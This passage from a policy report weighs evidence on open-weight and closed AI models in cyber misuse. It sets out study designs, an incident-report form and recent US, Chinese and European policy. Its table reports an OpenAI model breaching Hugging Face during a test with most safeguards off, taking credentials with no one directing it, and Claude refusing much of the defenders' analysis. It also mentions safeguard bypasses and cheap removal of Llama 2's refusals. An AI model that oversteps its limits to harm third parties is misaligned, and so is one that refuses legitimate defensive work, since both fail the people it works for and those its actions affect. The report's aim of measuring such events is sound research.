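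Lists from insurers and incident-response companies would be better, because both start from victims and so can include attacks by people who ran their own models. Analysts would make separate estimates for open-weight and closed models, which would reduce detection bias. Comparing more lists would not reveal attacks that no victim notices. The companies would also have to share enough detail for analysts to recognise the same incident on different lists, since every missed match inflates the estimated total.

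### Decoys, provider logs and interviews

Decoy servers imitate real targets and record whoever attacks them. Running a fixed set of decoys for months before and after a major open-weight release would show whether automated attacks increased, without relying on victims' reports. If the decoys recorded 100 attacks a month, researchers could reliably detect a rise of about 44% or more with one month of data on either side of the release, or about 24% or more with three months. Those figures assume that the attacks are independent, so researchers should treat hits on fifty decoys by the same attacker as one attack.

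Careful attackers may recognise a decoy and leave, so the method mostly measures unselective attacks. It also measures attempts rather than damage, and it rarely reveals which model the attacker used. Network operators would have to host the decoys and prevent anyone from using them to attack others.

Audited access to provider logs would help most in testing the claim that safeguards obstruct legitimate users. An independent auditor would draw 1,000 blocked requests at random and have experts judge whether each was legitimate. If the experts found 900 legitimate, the true share would probably lie between 88% and 92%. People outside the companies know much less than that now. Like the classifiers, the experts would have trouble telling defenders from attackers by their words alone, so the auditor should contact some of the users and check whether they had permission.

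Anthropic said in its June statement that it keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days. An auditor would therefore have to sample continuously, because a single visit at the end of December would miss the data from the previous eleven months.

Such audits could also cover some use of open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues point out that dedicated model-hosting companies know which models their customers use, so developers might be able to arrange monitoring with them. If several hosts and providers of closed models let an auditor confidentially match banned accounts across their services, the auditor could count how many people reappeared on another service. This count would be a minimum for displacement, because the auditor couldn't distinguish people who moved to a model on their own computer from those who gave up.

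Interviews can reach people who tried to misuse AI. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) draws on interviews with former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram, who described using AI for years. Interviewers could also ask convicted hackers what they did after a model refused to help. These interviews would cover people who were caught or who left their group, and they may misremember or say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. But few other sources can explain why someone gave up.

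### Predictions fixed in advance

People can fit almost any incident into what they already believe, but this is harder if they wrote down their predictions beforehand. In October 2026, Stephen Casper and three co-authors published the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen.

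As Casper explained to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the co-authors call an attack major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, thresholds that some AI laws also use. Casper considers it predictable that such an attack will probably be biological, chemical or digital, and that it will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

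Casper's expectation about models can help test whether strong safeguards matter, but not whether closed models are safer than open ones, because it groups open-weight models with weakly safeguarded ones. Suppose the first major attack has a 5% chance of involving a well-safeguarded closed model if strong safeguards work, and a 50% chance if they make no difference (both numbers are invented). An attack that fitted the expectation would then only roughly double the odds that strong safeguards work (95% against 50%), while an attack through a well-safeguarded closed model would divide those odds by ten.

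The word "poorly" could make this claim untestable. Juelich, one of Casper's co-authors, cites a US Government Accountability Office finding that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. If an attack involved any of the four, somebody could argue afterwards that its safeguards had been poor. The judges should decide now which models count as well safeguarded, and update the list whenever a new model comes out.

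The exact wording of a question can decide whether a forecast counts as correct. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts when a government would restrict the release of an AI system, and the median expert gave 25% odds by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came shortly after the survey closed, but it did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. Applying the wording strictly prevents forecasters from reinterpreting the question afterwards to avoid being wrong.

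A first major attack will also provide only one observation, and it may not happen for years. People would learn more, and sooner, from predictions about frequent events. Before the next strong open-weight release, critics and supporters of open weights could each register how much they expect attacks on a fixed set of decoys to change within three months. If critics predicted a 50% rise and supporters predicted none, the result would count against at least one side's prediction by the end of that period.

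### A minimal incident report

Most of these studies would be much cheaper to run if incident reports recorded a few more facts. Özcan and colleagues want national agencies to set up AI-specific teams to monitor incidents, including misuse of open-weight models, and to make their systems compatible through the OECD's common reporting framework. A report form would need about ten fields to support these studies. The July intrusion shows how these fields would work.

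| Field | Why researchers need it | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of first activity, first alert and containment | To see how much harm came before anyone acted | 9–13 July in production systems; an alert at OpenAI on 27 June |
| Model, version and how investigators identified it | To separate confirmed cases from guesses | An unreleased OpenAI model and GPT-5.6 Sol, confirmed by OpenAI |
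| Where the model ran, and on whose account | To know whether anyone could have monitored it | OpenAI's research systems; no customer account |
| Safeguards on, weakened, off or removed | To avoid judging safeguards that were not running | Most off or weakened |
| What the safeguards did | To measure success as well as failure | Some agents declined; the test continued |
| What the user did after a block | To estimate displacement | Not applicable, as no person directed the attack |
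| What the user could have done without the model | To estimate marginal risk | Not applicable |
| Harm before and after the first intervention | To estimate what the intervention prevented | Credentials and private data taken; timing only partly known |
| Who discovered it | To correct for detection bias | Hugging Face |
| Models the defenders tried, refusals and hours lost | To measure over-refusal | Claude refused a large part; GLM-5.2 did the analysis; hours lost unknown |

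Every field on the reporting form should accept "unknown", because some people will guess if they have to give an answer. Agencies should also accept reports of attacks that a safeguard stopped, since existing databases mostly leave these out. Victims may not want to disclose a break-in, so the agencies would probably have to keep individual reports confidential and publish only totals.

### Which design tests which claim

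A trial for responders and an audit of blocked requests would be the best studies to start with, since both could give clear answers without waiting for a disaster. The hardest claim to test will remain that releasing weights raises total harm, because every study design that addresses it depends on detected attacks.

| Design | Claim it tests | Main threat to validity | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
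| Trial with incident responders | Safeguards obstruct defenders; open weights help them | Models and tools differ as well as strictness | AI companies, security employers |
| Randomised waiting list | Strict defaults hold back legitimate testers | Teams report their own results | Anthropic or OpenAI |
| Trial with penetration testers | Safeguards prevent harm, through the quality of substitutes | Testers don't behave like criminals | AI companies, ethics boards |
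| June 2026 suspension | Blocked users switch models | Three-day baseline; GLM-5.2 came out the next day | OpenRouter, Anthropic |
| GLM-5.3 delay | Releasing weights raises total harm | Other models and defences changed too | Z.ai, hosts, incident-response companies |
| Limits on Grok | Safeguards prevent harm | Fading interest; users moving to the app | xAI, or a regulator |
| August biology update | Safeguards obstruct legitimate users | Seasonal changes in the work | Anthropic |
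| Case-control study | Attackers favour open-weight models | Intent affects the choice of model | Incident-response and testing firms |
| Capture-recapture | How many incidents each kind of model is involved in | Lists that are not independent | Insurers, incident-response companies |
| Decoy servers | Releasing weights raises attempted attacks | Skilled attackers avoid them | Network operators |
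| Audited logs | Safeguards obstruct legitimate users; blocked users move | Self-hosted use stays invisible | AI companies and hosts |
| Interviews with offenders | Blocked users give up or switch | Memory and selection | Prisons, courts, former offenders |
| Registered predictions | Any of the four, if the wording is exact | Vague terms; too few events | Both camps, and a neutral judge |

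## What have governments concluded while the evidence is incomplete?

Governments have had to set policy before anyone has run the studies that could settle the main claims. American officials have published more of their reasoning than most, and they rely more on tests of what models can do and comparisons with other technologies than on recorded misuse.

### The 2024 decision to monitor

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, received 332 public comments and wrote the report. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA recommended monitoring the risks and keeping the option of restricting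 future models.

NTIA counted only marginal risks, which it defined as risks that open weights add beyond those from closed models, from older technologies such as search engines, and from open models already available. The agency admitted that risks meeting all three conditions were hard to assess.

NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with biological and other weapons than they could find on the internet. It called the marginal risk from hacking uncertain, but mentioned one possible incident in which Meta's open-weight Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers obtain login details. It also cited a test of how easily people can remove safeguards, and a footnote in its *Public Safety* chapter puts the cost of removing them from one version of Llama 2 at under $200.

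NTIA preferred monitoring because a ban would have limited what researchers and regulators could learn, and because restrictions would burden developers of open models and so "should require significant evidence of risk". But it recognised that this evidence might arrive only after a dangerous model's release, when restrictions could no longer remove the model from circulation.

NTIA's solution was to watch closed models, because open ones tend to reach the same abilities months or years later. It called this interval the "policymaking runway". Officials would set thresholds in advance and consider acting when a closed model crossed one. The plan was sensible, but NTIA said the government lacked the capacity to carry it out, and the runway has been short. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers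 found comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out mandatory licensing.

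The order cites no incident or test. Its stated reason is that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations", which is an inference from what models can do. The Hugging Face intrusion happened five weeks later, so it did not influence the order. Under one provision, officials must make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get defensive AI tools, including covered models where appropriate. This is relevant to the intrusion because these are the kinds of victims least likely to have trusted access when they need it.

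Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed a much stricter rule on two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its directive required a licence to export either model to any foreign person (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The directive followed an actual finding, the safeguard bypass by Amazon's researchers.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that even the voluntary review would not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the plan. There is a reasonable case for the exemption. The strongest models are closed, so testing them gives early warning of what open ones will soon do, much as NTIA intended. Z.ai and Moonshot would also be unlikely to volunteer for an American review. But the exemption seems backwards in another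 respect, since a developer can repair or withdraw a closed model but not one that people have already downloaded. An American company planning to release the weights of a very capable model would skip a check that its closed competitors face.

The government finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that no outsider could be sure which models it covered. By then more than four months had passed since the order, about as long as GLM-5.3 took to follow Mythos Preview. Classified tests also do little to settle the public dispute, because outsiders can't check the results or the threshold.

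### Measures against Chinese models

In April, two House committees began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and in July they extended the inquiry to the food delivery company DoorDash. An aide told CNBC, in a report excerpted on Slashdot, that the committees were also asking whether "cyber defenders" had to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven.

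In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two stricter proposals. A House bill introduced on 1 October would bar federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department that also covers models derived from Chinese ones. By mid-October, neither was law, and the government had not put Chinese developers on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, for distillation (training a model on another model's answers). Z.ai was already on that list.

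Distillation may be a serious commercial grievance, but it is not evidence that anyone used the resulting models to cause harm. The two bans also depend on where a model comes from, not on whether its weights are public. An agency could still use an equally capable American open-weight model, and a criminal could still download GLM-5.3. The bans make more sense as protection against dependence on Chinese suppliers or hidden flaws in their models. The House bill has exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research, but a federal contractor investigating a break-in the way Hugging Face did might have to argue that one applied.

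### The House report of November 2026

The two committees published their findings on 20 November. They examined, among other things, the models' origin, training data and possible distillation, and how companies acquire them (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). They drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories (Smalley, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026).

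The committees' most detailed public evidence concerns adoption. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses a Chinese model in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. The committees acknowledge that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the committees call the company cases "illustrative, not exhaustive".

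Over a few days in late September and early October, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese-developed security-testing tool running on a DeepSeek model. The harm was real, but the attacker may have used DeepSeek's own hosted service, as many people do. The incident is evidence against releasing weights only if the attacker ran the model privately and had no equally good substitute.

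The committees cite tests of GLM-5.3 by Anthropic and the US government, and conclude from them that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in hacking. But their own example is a model that matched an American one from five months earlier, which is close to the usual estimate of the gap. The difference is that a model five months behind can now do more damage. The think tank CNAS (2026) had made this point in June, when it argued for judging Chinese systems by what they can do, "not just how far behind they are".

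The committees reason mainly by analogy with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms companies. Congress heard warnings about their equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The analogy works for hidden flaws, and the committees may be right that altered copies of a model are harder to trace than telecoms equipment. It works less well for dependence on a supplier, because a downloaded model keeps running even if its developer stops cooperating.

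Smalley writes that the report's 12 recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, testing them systematically, and building an American open-weight alternative. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models inside a product. This would help researchers too, since investigators often can't tell which model was involved in an incident.

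| Decision | Incidents cited | Tests cited | Main inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report, 2024 | One possible theft of login details with Llama 2 | Studies of weapons risk and of removing safeguards | Open models will follow closed ones |
| Executive order, June 2026 | None | None, but it requires new ones | Hacking ability creates a security risk |
| Bans on official use of Chinese models, proposed by October 2026 | Distillation in the wider debate, not attacks | None in Zhou's account | A model's origin predicts its risk |
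| House report, November 2026 | South Korean bank breaches | GLM-5.3's hacking ability | Chinese AI will follow Huawei's path |

### China and Europe

In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as an endorsement of open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi called for security and "controllability" in the same speech, and argues that the government has not decided how to balance these with openness. The government has the power to stop releases, so Webster infers that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable. He doubts fear of dissidents would change their minds, because China already monitors its internet closely, but thinks hacking threats to Chinese interests might.

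The EU's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless they pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Officials can apply this rule before a model is released, but training compute is a rough guide to danger. NTIA gave a similar warning about model size, noting that Meta's Llama 3 8B outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several tests.

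### Who should have to prove their case?

Some people argue that developers should show a model is safe before releasing it, because a release is permanent. NTIA agrees that a release can't feasibly be reversed. The French company Mistral published one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central control. If officials wait for incidents, the model that caused them will remain available, whereas officials can lift a mistaken restriction at any time.

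Opponents reply that restrictions immediately take tools away from defenders and give control over AI to the few companies and officials who decide who gets access. They argue that these harms are certain, while the harm that restrictions prevent is only a forecast. NTIA listed less concentrated control of the market and better protection of confidential data among the benefits of open weights.

Restrictions can also outlast the reason for them. The US government lifted its June directive in under three weeks, but Fable 5, a closed model, returned with stricter cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic did not loosen substantially until September. A ban on open weights could do more lasting damage, since companies that had stopped developing open-weight models would need time and money to start again.

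Supporters of restrictions can answer that a slow recovery is still a recovery. This is a good answer if the restriction keeps a dangerous ability out of circulation, but an American rule can't do that if Moonshot publishes an equally capable model the next month. Americans would then face the drawbacks of the restriction while attackers downloaded the Chinese model.

A simple formula shows what the two sides disagree about. Delaying a release is worthwhile if

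p × d × H > C,

where p is the chance that the release would be a serious mistake, H is the harm it would then add, d is the chance that the delay reveals the mistake in time to prevent that harm, and C is the cost of the delay to legitimate users. Suppose p is 2%, d is 50%, H is 1,000 units and C is 5 (all invented). The delay prevents 10 units of harm on average and costs 5, so it is worthwhile. If a similar model is already public and H is only 100, the delay prevents 1 unit and is not.

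Permanence makes H larger, because nobody can cut the harm short by withdrawing the model. But d matters just as much, and the argument about permanence doesn't cover it. If nobody tests the model or prepares defences during the delay, d is zero and the delay has drawbacks but no benefits.

It therefore seems reasonable for the burden of proof to depend on what people can already download. If a new model can do little that existing open-weight models can't, those who want to restrict it should have to show what the restriction would prevent. If it would make a dangerous ability freely available for the first time, the developer should have to show why the release is safe enough. This rule would also need a limit on total risk, since releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot.

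### What staged release could show

Several options between a ban and an immediate release use the delay to learn about a model's risks. One is a staged release, in which a developer gives access to more people over time, perhaps starting with vetted researchers, then offering the model as a hosted service, and publishing the weights last. NTIA says this can allow risks to emerge at one stage before the next begins, and notes that serious research can take weeks, months or even years.

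A short hosted stage reveals little about rare misuse. Suppose a hosted model attracts an average of one serious attack a month that its provider would recognise. The chance of seeing none in t months is e^(−t), so a two-week stage has about a 60% chance of seeing none. Reducing that to 5% would take three months. That is a long time for a developer whose competitors are about to release something similar, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks. The hosted stage also misses people who avoid monitored services, such as offenders who generate abuse images offline.

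A short delay before a model's weights are released can still be useful for testing and repair. Government testers examined Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out, so such checks are practical even for Chinese models. Defenders with early access could look for flaws in important software and fix them. The number of serious flaws they fixed before the release would be direct evidence that the delay helped.

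Özcan and colleagues, who work at a European think tank, would go further by making each step towards openness depend on demonstrated safety. Since users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, a developer would have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability even after hostile retraining, that existing open models already provide it, or that defences can cope with it. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss shows how a developer might assess the first two. Such tests are expensive, so a strict requirement could leave only the largest companies able to release weights, concentrating power as opponents fear. Publicly funded testing would reduce that problem.

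| Proposal | Evidence needed first | Evidence it would produce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government preview | Tests of hacking ability | Results for officials, partly classified | May exempt open weights |
| Staged release | Monitoring, and a rule for when to stop | Misuse attempts, and flaws fixed before release | Misses people who avoid monitoring |
| Release tied to demonstrated safety | Tests without safeguards, and a pass mark | A comparison with models already public | Costly for small developers |
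| NTIA's thresholds for action | Regular comparisons of open and closed models | A record of whether officials acted when a model crossed the line | Little time to act |

All four need someone to decide in advance what result would stop a release. Otherwise a developer under pressure from competitors can treat an ambiguous result as permission to publish, while a cautious official can treat it as a reason to wait.
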